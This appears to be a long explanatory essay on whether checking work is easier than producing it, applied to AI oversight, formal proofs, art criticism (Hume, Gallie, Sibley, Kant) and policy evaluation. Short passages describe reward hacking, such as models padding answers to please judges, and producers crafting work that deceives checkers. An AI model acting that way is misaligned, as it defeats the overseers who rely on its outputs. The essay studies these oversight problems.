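# Checking versus producing when quality is contested, in art and policy

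## What a verification predicate is and what the checking argument needs from it

The checking-producing asymmetry is the claim that testing a proposed answer takes less work or skill than finding an acceptable one. The idea has a precise form in computer science. People also rely on it loosely in everyday life, when they review books they could not have written or choose between phones they could not have built. It matters to AI safety because the people who train and oversee AI systems increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced. If judging is easier than producing, they can keep supervising systems that outperform them, at least for a while.

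In most of the clear examples where checking is easier than producing, a definite test separates good answers from bad ones. Art and policy mostly lack such a test. Competent critics disagree about which novels are good, and competent economists and officials disagree about which policies are good. Often they disagree about the standard itself as well as how well a given work or policy meets it. Whether checking is still easier in these fields depends on what makes it easier in the clear examples.

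### The claim in computer science

A verification predicate is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether a proposed answer to a problem is acceptable. We can write it as R(x, y), where x is the problem and y the proposed answer. In sudoku, x is the printed grid with its clues, y is a filled grid, and R(x, y) holds when y keeps every clue and each row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. A checker has 27 groups of nine cells to look over, and anyone who knows the rules will get the same result. Finding y is harder. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 blanks, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but ruling them out still takes work.

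Computer scientists call the class of problems with a test of this kind NP. More exactly, a yes-or-no question about an input x, such as "does this grid have a solution?", is in NP if there is a relation R that a computer can evaluate quickly, and the answer is yes exactly when some reasonably short y satisfies R(x, y). "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of x, like n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. (For sudoku this means grids of ever larger size, since a computer can easily solve a nine-by-nine grid.) P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given y. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether everything in NP is also in P, so that answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

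The P versus NP question is about how hard it is to find something that passes a given test, R. A proof that P and NP differ would show that for some R, finding is much harder than testing in the worst case. It would not explain where R comes from, and it would not apply to problems that have no R. Until someone supplies a test, "What is the best ending for this novel?" is not a problem in the theory's sense, so it cannot be classed as a hard problem in NP.

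### The claim as applied to AI

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, some process scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For arithmetic or programming, the score can come from an answer key or a set of test cases. Summaries and poems have no equivalent, so developers use human judgment instead, usually indirectly. A reward model is trained on human judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a human evaluator. Either can score an output against each item in a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. All of these methods are open to reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For instance, a model whose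 judges tend to favour long answers may simply learn to write longer ones.

In the December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, based much of a research plan on the claim that "evaluation is easier than generation". Under the plan, AI systems would do most of the research on making AI safe, and people would concentrate on evaluating that research with help from AI assistants. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a code base too large for anyone to review reliably. Once a second model points to a particular line and an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

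The 2022 essay draws its evidence from NP problems, spectators who can tell which team is winning, shoppers comparing smartphones, employers assessing staff, and peer review. These examples are not all evidence for the same thing. In sport, the rules define R, and the scoreboard shows the result. A shopper finds out which phone they prefer, and another shopper may prefer a different one without either being mistaken.

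The most concrete figures come from peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The figure also uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, since nobody has an independent test of a paper's worth. Leike claims the result only for "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". That task does have a verification predicate, defined by the committee's decision.

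The essay also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted dog picture. Work may also be much harder to judge if it was built to deceive the evaluator, or if it is code that is too dangerous to run. In the 2023 talk, Leike added economic policy to the doubtful cases, asking, "do we really have a good system for figuring out what is good policy?" His question suggests that institutions evaluate policy badly, but it doesn't settle whether a single right evaluation exists.

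### Selection, and the replies to it

A well-known objection is that the intuition comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the theory supports the claim that checking is easier than producing only for problems where checking is easy. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a computer program that halts, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The everyday examples may have the same bias, since people tend to buy, commission and hold contests for things whose quality they can recognise.

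Defenders of the claim reply that delegation doesn't require being able to check every possible answer. A client who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The client can also ask for evidence along with the answer. For example, a product of two primes is easy to make but, when large, hard to recognise, because every published method for factoring such numbers on ordinary computers is slow. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the client can check the answer with one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

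Critics answer that the checking argument works only if the producer is cooperative. A producer who is optimising against the checker will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. Defenders reply that a second system can point out the flaw, which is then easy to confirm. They cite contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, where laypeople can usually see the trick once it is explained. But confirming one flaw is a much smaller task than confirming that there are none, which is a claim about every possible input. Critics add that nobody would notice the cases where a correct explanation failed to convince. The defenders' best answer is to measure how often this happens in fields where something other than argument settles the matter. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in.

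For software, this exchange leaves the claim reasonably well supported, at least as a reason to expect useful delegation, though nobody in it shows how to certify that a program has no flaws. In art and policy the problem arises earlier, because the defenders' arguments all assume that both sides will recognise a flaw when they see it. A poet told that the metre breaks in the third stanza, or a minister told that a housing plan costs landlords money, may accept the observation but deny that it is a defect. The critic cannot then settle the matter with a demonstration, as someone can prove a security flaw by breaking into the system.

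### Costly tests, unknown tests and no one test

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, turned the asymmetry into a prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). The "verifier's law" of the title holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei gives five conditions for this:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
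3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The other conditions depend on the first, because until people agree on what quality is, a check cannot track it and nobody can rank solutions by it. Wei labels this condition "objective truth", although the wording describes agreement, and a whole profession can agree on something false. Engineering also helps least with this condition. Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier, as an answer key does for competition mathematics and a good set of test cases does for code. An answer key for poems would only record somebody's taste. Wei also remarks that benchmarks failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the record of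 AI solving one benchmark after another comes from tasks that people had already selected for having an agreed test.

Checking may be hard because the test takes too much time or money. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but would take years to assess in a general population. More money, more time and AI assistance all help in such cases.

In other cases people share a test but do not know how to write it down. They agree almost perfectly about which photographs show a cat, but programmers never managed to state the rule, so they trained models on labelled examples instead. The examples helped because people's labels followed a single pattern.

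Sometimes there is no single test. Suppose two experienced readers rank the same ten poems differently, each gives the same ranking again a month later, and neither has overlooked anything on the page. Spending more on the evaluation would only record both rankings more exactly. A model trained on the pooled verdicts will still produce a score for any poem. That score averages two standards, but it will look just like the one from the cat model.

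### Four requirements

For a checker's yes to carry the weight that plans for overseeing AI put on it, the test has to meet four requirements.

1. The test is shared. Everyone who relies on the verdict would apply the same R. Otherwise each person has only an evaluator-relative predicate, a test that belongs to one evaluator, so that the same work may pass for one person and fail for another. Checking may be easy for each of them, but one person's yes no longer settles anything for the rest.
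2. The test is fixed before anyone sees the outputs. The asymmetry compares finding y with testing y under a single R. If reading the outputs changes the standard, the producer and the checker were working to different tests, and part of the producer's job, deciding what is worth making, has moved over to the checker.
3. The test is statable. Two people with the same unspoken taste can check each other's work perfectly well, so easy checking does not strictly need this. Handing the checking to an assistant or a machine does, and so does telling the producer what to aim at or auditing a verdict afterwards.
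4. The work itself decides the result. R takes x and y and nothing else. If the verdict depends on how the public receives the work, or on what happens in the years after a government adopts it, then no inspection of y can settle the matter on the day when the checker has to decide.

Low cost is not on the list, because an expensive test is still a test.

### A proof that passes

Mathematical proof meets these requirements about as well as anything does. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with the company's model, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)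 certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's common library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, and several separately written proof checkers confirmed that the proof is valid, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines or trust Alpöge or Claude.

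People still had to agree on the statement, which is less automatic than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such announcements, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The coded version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The guide also reports that OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Agreeing on a predicate therefore takes work in mathematics too, but specialists there can normally finish that work, because nobody defends the faulty statement once someone points out the zero.

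Lean's check of the Riemann proof cannot show whether the proof is illuminating. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct again. Both versions pass the check, though most readers would much prefer the short one. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to define a proof as something people can share and learn from, which would exclude this one.

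"Illuminating" is hard to reconcile with any of the four requirements. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written three months before the Riemann result, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification. He also argues that a proof can be too slickly written, because the awkward passages in a human text show the reader where the difficulty lies. A judge who rewards smoothness and one who agrees with Tao will rank the same two write-ups in opposite orders, and a judge may well come to agree with him only after reading a few hundred smooth ones. Other mathematicians must also accept a result, by digesting it and building on it, and Tao says that authors and their tools cannot complete this process by themselves.

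In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians define "motivated explanation" more firmly and give academic credit for novel and compelling ones. A definition might make the standard easier to state, but a committee would still have to decide which explanations are compelling, and a number theorist and a second-year student would probably choose different ones.

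## Why disputes about good art do not settle

Mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is valid can run a checker. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two wine tasters who, by luck, got a similar check on their judgement. As Sancho Panza tells it, two of his kinsmen tasted wine from a cask that everyone expected to be excellent. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other said it was good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laughed at them both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

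The key settled the argument because even people with no palate could recognise it. It proved that the cask contained iron and leather, and so that the kinsmen could taste things the others had missed. It did not prove that the wine was good, or that a trace of iron makes wine worse. A drinker who enjoyed the metallic taste could accept the evidence of the key and still think the wine was good.

### What could do the key's job for a poem

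Hume starts from a sceptical argument that only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true, while a thousand different feelings about the same poem may all be right, because a feeling does not represent anything in the poem. He accepts much of this, including the idea that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object. But he rejects the conclusion that all tastes are equal, which he thinks nobody believes when two writers differ enough in quality. He considers it as absurd to put John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton as to say that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

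Nobody yet ranks Ogilby with Milton, but Hume's other example of an absurd comparison has lasted less well. He thought it equally ridiculous to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, with the essayist Joseph Addison. Bunyan's book has since become a classic, and plenty of readers today would put him above Addison. So a judgment that seems beyond dispute may be disputed later.

Hume's equivalent of the key is a set of general rules that critics draw from admired models. To answer someone with bad taste, a critic can state a principle of art, illustrate it with examples that person already enjoys, and then show that it applies to the disputed work. For instance, a reader who finds the last line of a poem flat might agree that a plain sentence can be moving after several ornate ones, feel the effect in a speech from *King Lear*, and then notice the same construction in the poem.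 Hume thinks such a reader has to conclude that the fault lies in himself.

This works well on a reader who has overlooked something, but less well on one who sees the construction and still finds the line flat, because that reader can say that the effect succeeds in *Lear* and fails here. Hume cannot easily object, because on his account the rules are only observations about what has generally pleased people, and a supposed fault that turns out to please was never a fault. A reader's response can therefore overturn a rule, whereas no drinker's response could have changed the fact that there was a key in the barrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out that he also never gives a clear example of a rule.

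Hume offers two other possible standards of taste. One is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who combine good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small things), practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. The other is whether a work continues to please people across ages and cultures. Homer still pleased readers in the Paris and London of Hume's day, as he had in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, despite every change of government, religion and language. Hume says fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular only for a time and only in some places.

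Even with all this in place, Hume admits that some differences remain and that neither side is to blame for them. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people forgive twenty absurdities for one fine stroke, while others can't stop noticing the absurdities. People also warm more easily to characters who resemble those of their own age and country. Hume thinks it makes no sense to argue over such preferences, "because there is no standard, by which they can be decided". This is a large concession, because serious critics usually argue about works that all have some merit, and those arguments are more like choosing between Ovid and Horace than between Milton and Ogilby.

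### The charge of circularity

Critics have long complained that the essay is circular, because it defines good works as those that true judges approve of and identifies true judges by their approval of good works. Under such a test, any clique with a consistent taste could declare its favourites good and then cite them as proof of its own judgement.

Hume saw the difficulty and replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy took up this reply and considered each of the five marks in turn. According to a blog post by Searle (2017), which quotes him, Kivy conceded that two of them, practice and comparison, presuppose what they are meant to establish. Practice means long acquaintance with a kind of beauty, and comparison means weighing degrees of excellence, so we would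 already have to recognise beauty and excellence to know that a critic had the right experience.

The other three look easier to test independently. To test a taster's delicacy, someone could put a little iron in half the glasses and see whether the taster picks them out. An editor could similarly test a critic by changing one word in a sonnet, and could check for prejudice by hiding the author's name. But the altered sonnet only shows whether the critic notices the change. Whether the change matters, and whether noticing it makes someone a better judge of the whole poem, are again questions about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier interpreters saw a circle here, but since Kivy they have tended to see a regress, in which each answer raises a new evaluative question.

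Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, defends Hume by arguing that Hume has a way to identify good art that is logically independent of what true judges say. Survival over time could be such a test. We can learn that readers in four cities admired Homer without first knowing which of them were true judges. We could then look for critics who respond to Homer and other works that have survived, and ask them about new poems.

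If this works, the definition is not circular, but the test is slow. Survival depends on what readers do over centuries, not on the work alone, so the test cannot be applied to a new poem. Critics chosen for admiring Homer might also be good only at recognising poems like Homer's. And scholars disagree about whether Hume's true judges would all give the same verdict. Some take them to be ideal critics who never differ, while others take them to be real people with blameless differences in preference, who may reach no joint verdict on the poems that people most want judged.

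### A championship without points

Hume attributes most disagreement to prejudice or a lack of practice or delicacy. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie describes a kind of disagreement that would persist among people with none of these defects. He imagines a championship in a game something like skittles, where every team bowls at a set of objects in its own style. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others might concentrate on height, swerve or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no points or official judges to decide which team that is, and the season never ends.

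Each team has a core of loyal supporters and tries to win over uncommitted ones, partly by how well it plays and partly by how loudly and persuasively its core supporters talk. At any moment one team has the largest following, and everyone may agree that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own team the true champions, not just out of loyalty but because they believe it plays best, and they try to convince other people of this. The teams are therefore competing both for the title and over what should count as deserving it.

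Better measurement would not help, because supporters can agree on the scores and still weight them differently. Suppose everyone gives the speed team 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for direction, and the direction team 5 for speed and 9 for direction. A supporter who gives speed 70% of the weight scores the speed team 7.8 and the direction team 6.2. A supporter who gives direction 70% reverses those totals. Equal weights produce a tie at 7, but choosing them also means taking a view about how to play the game.

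Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use involves endless disputes about its proper use, and he thinks people can conduct those disputes with respectable arguments. He begins with five conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, which means that applying it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
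3. People can describe it in various ways, ranking its parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. The concept is open. Changing circumstances can modify what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some appreciation of their criteria. It uses the concept both to attack and to defend.

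In a footnote, Gallie sketches why the first four belong together. If an achievement has several parts, people can describe it by putting different parts first. They have a reason to insist on one description because the concept expresses approval; if it only classified facts, insisting would be silly. Experience might still lead everyone to agree on a single ranking, but the concept's openness keeps the question unsettled, since future conditions may reveal virtues in a team's style that nobody had noticed.

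That last step shows that any agreement could break down, but not that agreement will never form. *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (Van der Burg, 2016) allows for this by distinguishing contestable concepts, which are open to dispute, from contested ones, which people actually dispute. A community may agree about democracy for a generation even though the concept is contestable.

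Art is one of Gallie's examples. At different times people have located artistic achievement mainly in the work, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition, or communication between artist and audience. He finds the same variation in the technical term "colouration", which critics may use to praise the arrangement of pigments on a surface, an impression of mass or distance, the suggestion of natural forms, or something individual in how the painter sees. Democracy may likewise mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of political office, or that citizens take part continuously at all levels. A reform that gives more power to citizens' meetings and less to elected parties could make a country more democratic on one ranking of these features and less so on another.

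One objection is that the parties are using the same name for different concepts. One team is trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight, so giving the two achievements different names should end the quarrel. Some quarrels do end this way. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), describes two people who disagree about an object's beauty because one looks only at its form and the other considers what it is for. Ornament that pleases the eye may be wrong for a church. Kant says that both judges are right in their own way, and that we can settle many disputes by pointing this out.

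Gallie replies by adding two conditions that separate contested concepts from confused ones. First, the parties must all derive their use of the concept from an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an original team or a long tradition of play. Second, it must be plausible that continued competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible. The speed team and the direction team each claim to be carrying on the same game in the right way, and neither would give up that claim if given a new name. The speed team might not have become so fast if it had not needed to win supporters from its rivals.

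These additions are the weakest part of the theory. Gallie grants that the exemplar condition does not apply directly to art, which has had many separate traditions, though he thinks it is fairly easy to tell in any intelligent discussion which tradition is the exemplar. He also grants that it is usually very hard to decide whether competition has led to the best development. Van der Burg drops the exemplar requirement and treats the benefits of competition as possible but not guaranteed. He also reports a suggestion from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that a common problem, rather than a common exemplar, could hold a concept together. That seems a better answer to the objection, at least where people have to act together. For example, a jury with one prize to award still has to choose a book, however many words for "good" it invents.

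Gallie insists that arguments in these disputes have real force, even though the disputes can't be settled by a general principle. He imagines a wavering supporter of a team whose style lies midway between two others. A brilliant performance by the speed team makes him see more fully something he had always valued in the original way of playing, and he changes sides. The same performance slightly shakes his more committed companions and makes supporters of more distant teams take notice. His conversion is reasonable, given where he started. But the performance is conclusive evidence only for someone already close to changing his mind, whereas a checker such as Lean gives every user the same verdict whatever they believed beforehand.

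### Everyone should agree, but nobody can prove it

Gallie explains why people keep arguing about what art is. Kant asks why a remark about a single beautiful thing should invite argument at all. Someone who enjoys the smell of a flower does not expect everyone else to enjoy it, and the same smell may give another person a headache. But according to Kant, someone who calls the flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, even though the remark still reports a pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls these two features universality and subjectivity, and for Kant a judgement of taste must have both.

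No proof can make people agree that a work of art is good. If I don't like a poem, I won't start to like it because a hundred people praise it or because it follows respected rules. Kant contrasts this with eyesight. If I see a forest in the distance and everyone else sees a town, their reports are good evidence that I am wrong. If everyone else admires a poem that I don't, I have a reason to read it again, but no proof that I misjudged it. Kant gives the example of a young poet who thinks highly of his own verses whatever the public and his friends say, and changes his mind only later, once practice has sharpened his judgement.

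Kant distinguishes a dispute, which the parties hope to settle by proof from definite concepts, from a quarrel, in which they seek agreement without such a proof. He holds that we can only quarrel about taste. This looks contradictory, because if judgements of taste rest on concepts, proof should be possible, and if they don't, it is hard to see what entitles anyone to demand agreement. Kant's solution is that they rest on an indeterminate concept of something beyond the senses that underlies both nature and humanity. We can know nothing through this concept, so it cannot supply a proof. Even if Kant is right, this shows only that the demand for agreement is coherent. It doesn't help two people who make opposite demands about the same poem find out which demand is justified.

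The philosopher Frank Sibley argues in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters, but that it takes some taste to notice that the painting is delicate or that the novel is tightly knit. Sibley calls "delicate" and "tightly knit" aesthetic terms. They apply because of non-aesthetic features, such as pale colours, but he argues that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

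Frank Sibley compares aesthetic concepts such as "delicate" with other concepts. A figure is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but a person can do so many clever things that nobody could deny they are intelligent. An offer and an acceptance can be enough for a valid contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it. "Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. If we are told that a vase in the next room is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, it may be delicate, but it may also be insipid, because the two qualities go with nearly the same features. More detail would not settle the question, because the same pale patch that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

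Sibley allows that features can rule a term out. A painting of only one or two very pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background cannot be garish. He also allows a few marginal exceptions in which a description guarantees that a term applies, such as a description of a face so disfigured that it must be ugly. Outside those cases, someone with no taste who collected rules about delicate objects could often say the right thing, but he would be guessing. A slight change in the object could make his answer wrong, and he would not notice if someone gave him a false explanation of why something was delicate.

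People with taste judge art better by looking at it, and critics help them look. Critics point to a line or a patch of colour, use metaphors, compare the picture with others, repeat themselves and gesture. Often the other person then sees what the critic saw. When this fails, the critic may decide that the other person lacks sensitivity, and the other person may decide that there was nothing to see. They could settle whether a figure has fourteen sides by counting them together, but they have no similar test for what the critic saw.

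If Sibley is right, the test for "delicate" is hard to state, but that does not imply that people will disagree about what is delicate. Everyone with a trained eye might call the same vases delicate, just as people agree about which photographs show a cat without being able to state the rule. Sibley sets aside the question of whether a delicate vase is a good one. The rankings in Gallie's championship are the better guide to that question, because two people can agree that a poem is delicate and a little thin and still disagree about how much each quality matters.

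### What follows when a dispute persists

One possible conclusion is that there is no fact about which work is better. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley's thesis and argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them, even when the works are very similar. It concludes that our comparative judgements have no rational basis at all. If so, good poems have no verification predicate R for anyone to discover. Each reader may still have an evaluator-relative predicate, but one reader's yes is evidence about that reader. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the example of Milton and Ogilby. It also does not follow from the persistence of disputes, since a question can have an answer even if people have no method for settling it.

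Someone might instead conclude that there is a fact but no decisive test for it. According to Van der Burg, Ronald Dworkin took this kind of view about law, holding that one interpretation of a contested concept can be better than the rest and give the right answer, even when lawyers still disagree. For poems, this means that R exists but nobody can run it in a way that others must accept. Every critic, jury or trained model is then a stand-in for R. When two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to look for better judges and give them more time. But nobody can directly measure how often a stand-in is wrong, because that would require a decisive test.

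There may also be several correct standards. This fits Hume's blameless differences and is a natural way to read Gallie, although he stops short of declaring every contestant right. Each standard is then a separate predicate, R₁, R₂ and so on, and each may be quite definite, but "Is this a good poem?" has no single answer until someone says which predicate to use. A reader can still be wrong by misapplying a correct standard or by using an incorrect one. Milton is better than Ogilby by every correct standard, while Ovid is better than Horace by some and worse by others. Knowing that a work is good by one standard can therefore leave open whether it is good by another that someone else has good reason to use. Somebody also has to decide which standards are correct, which raises the same problem as choosing Hume's true judges.

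The three conclusions lead to partly different predictions about what happens when people show each other what they have missed. If their verdicts then converge, they probably shared a test that some of them had applied badly, as the people who laughed at Sancho's kinsmen had. If they still disagree after each side has seen everything the other can point to, a single shared test becomes less likely. Someone who believes in a hidden fact can still say that one side lacks sensitivity, but that claim is weak without independent evidence, such as that side's failure to notice the altered word in the sonnet. Researchers can measure how often critics converge.

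Disputes about a work may have different causes. Readers may often disagree about whether a rhyme is forced or a character's motive makes sense because one of them overlooked something. Disputes about which of two admired books is better are more likely to involve several standards, and the person who asks for a verdict has to choose one before anyone can check the answer.

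## Which parts of a policy can be checked

A judgement about a policy is partly a forecast, which is much less true of a judgement about a poem. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage expects pay to rise and few people to lose their jobs. Employment figures may show a few years later that this was wrong. The supporter also thinks the extra pay is worth the lost jobs. Employment figures cannot refute this, because they measure how many jobs disappeared and how much pay rose, but not how much extra pay makes up for one lost job.

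We can write the two parts separately. Suppose a policy p has effects e₁(p), e₂(p) and so on, such as jobs lost and extra pay, and evaluator i gives them the weights wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂ and so on. The evaluator's score for the policy is then

Vᵢ(p) = wᵢ₁e₁(p) + wᵢ₂e₂(p) + …

The weights have an index i because they belong to one evaluator, but the effects have none because a policy eliminates the same number of jobs regardless of who evaluates it. If two people disagree about the score because they made different forecasts, the outcome can show that at least one of them was wrong. But they may both have forecast every effect correctly and still disagree because their weights differ.

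The split is not perfectly clean. Deciding which effects to include in the formula is already a judgement about what matters. Experience can also change people's weights without proving the new ones correct. For example, a voter may start to care more about unemployment after a neighbour loses a job. Some people refuse to add up effects in this way because they think no amount of extra income can justify violating someone's rights. Even so, the formula helps to identify the disagreements that more evidence could settle. Supporters in Gallie's championship could agree on each team's scores and still weight them differently. People can also agree on a policy's effects and weight them differently, though those effects may take decades to become known.

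### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) makes the best-known argument that policies cannot be checked like proofs. It contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, which include nearly all questions of public policy. It lists ten properties of wicked problems, five of which make policies hard to check, for different reasons.

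Two of the five are mainly about missing facts. A wicked problem has no immediate or ultimate test, because a policy has consequences almost indefinitely, and later ones may outweigh all its early benefits. Each attempt is also a "one-shot operation". A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. If we knew all the consequences in advance, both difficulties would disappear.

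A third property is that solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and full knowledge would not change this. Rittel and Webber say that many parties are equally entitled to judge a plan, that none of them has the power to set the rules for judging it, and that their judgments will vary with their interests and values. Even when everyone knows exactly what a new road will do, it may solve a commuter's problem and create one for the people whose street it crosses.

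The remaining two properties mix facts with values. The first is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty might result from a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health, and each diagnosis suggests a remedy. Which cause matters most is partly a factual question. But a problem is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, so people with different values will describe different problems. The second is that a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They could always trace the consequences further, which is a factual task, but deciding what is good enough is a matter of values.

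Optimisation models find the best plan once someone has specified the options, the constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber argue that specifying these is the wicked part of the problem. A computer can check whether one plan scores higher than another on the chosen measure, but by then people have already made the most contested decision.

The main criticism of the theory is that "wicked" and "tame" are matters of degree. The political scientists John Alford and Brian Head, for example, have proposed grading problems by their complexity and by how much the people involved disagree. Rittel and Webber partly invite this criticism by calling their own contrast a "cartoon". They also describe an earlier period when planners paved streets, piped in clean water and built sewers, with broad agreement about the goals. Those were also public policies, and people could check results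 such as whether the water was clean.

The factual parts of a policy can often be checked, because governments can try many policies in a few places first, or reverse them. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and compared how employment changed in the two states. Their comparison was a test of minimum wages, though not a conclusive one. People disagree about values more on some policies than on others, but pilot schemes do little to reduce that disagreement. People agreed about sewers because nearly everyone wanted to avoid cholera, but there is no similar agreement about how much a lost job matters.

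### One hypothesis and 73 teams

Even the factual part can be hard to settle when everyone has the same data. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that hires more police to reduce street crime. Arrests go up, and offences also rise, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Critics can say the plan failed, while supporters can say crime would have risen even more without the extra officers. To decide between them, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and there are many defensible ways to do that.

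In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for one hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data from an international survey on whether government should be responsible for things like jobs, pensions and health care. The data covered 31 countries in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, and the organisers added figures on how many immigrants each country had and how fast that number was changing. Each team reproduced results from an earlier study, submitted a plan for its own analysis, and then ran it. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

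The 71 teams that produced numbers reported 1,253 estimates. With each team weighted equally, a little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also stated conclusions in words, and some gave two because they thought the two measures of immigration tested different things. In 54 of the 89 conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis. In 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said these data could not test it.

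The organisers then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, and they surveyed the researchers' expertise and beliefs. These factors left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained. Combinations of choices may explain some of the rest, but there were too few teams to test many of them. The share of a team's own tests that supported the hypothesis accounted for only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded, so researchers with similar numbers often read them differently.

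Part of the trouble was that the organisers let each team decide what counted as support for the hypothesis. The hypothesis was factual, but each team judged it by something like its own standard. A more exact question would probably have narrowed the spread of the teams' answers.

The results may also look more dramatic than they are. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agreed that the estimated effects were consistently small and that they should have paid more attention to this. One team can find a statistically significant effect and another not, even when both find that immigration makes little difference. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science by many-analyst studies*, the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that some studies of this kind have made science look less credible than it is, partly because they failed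 to identify where the variation came from.

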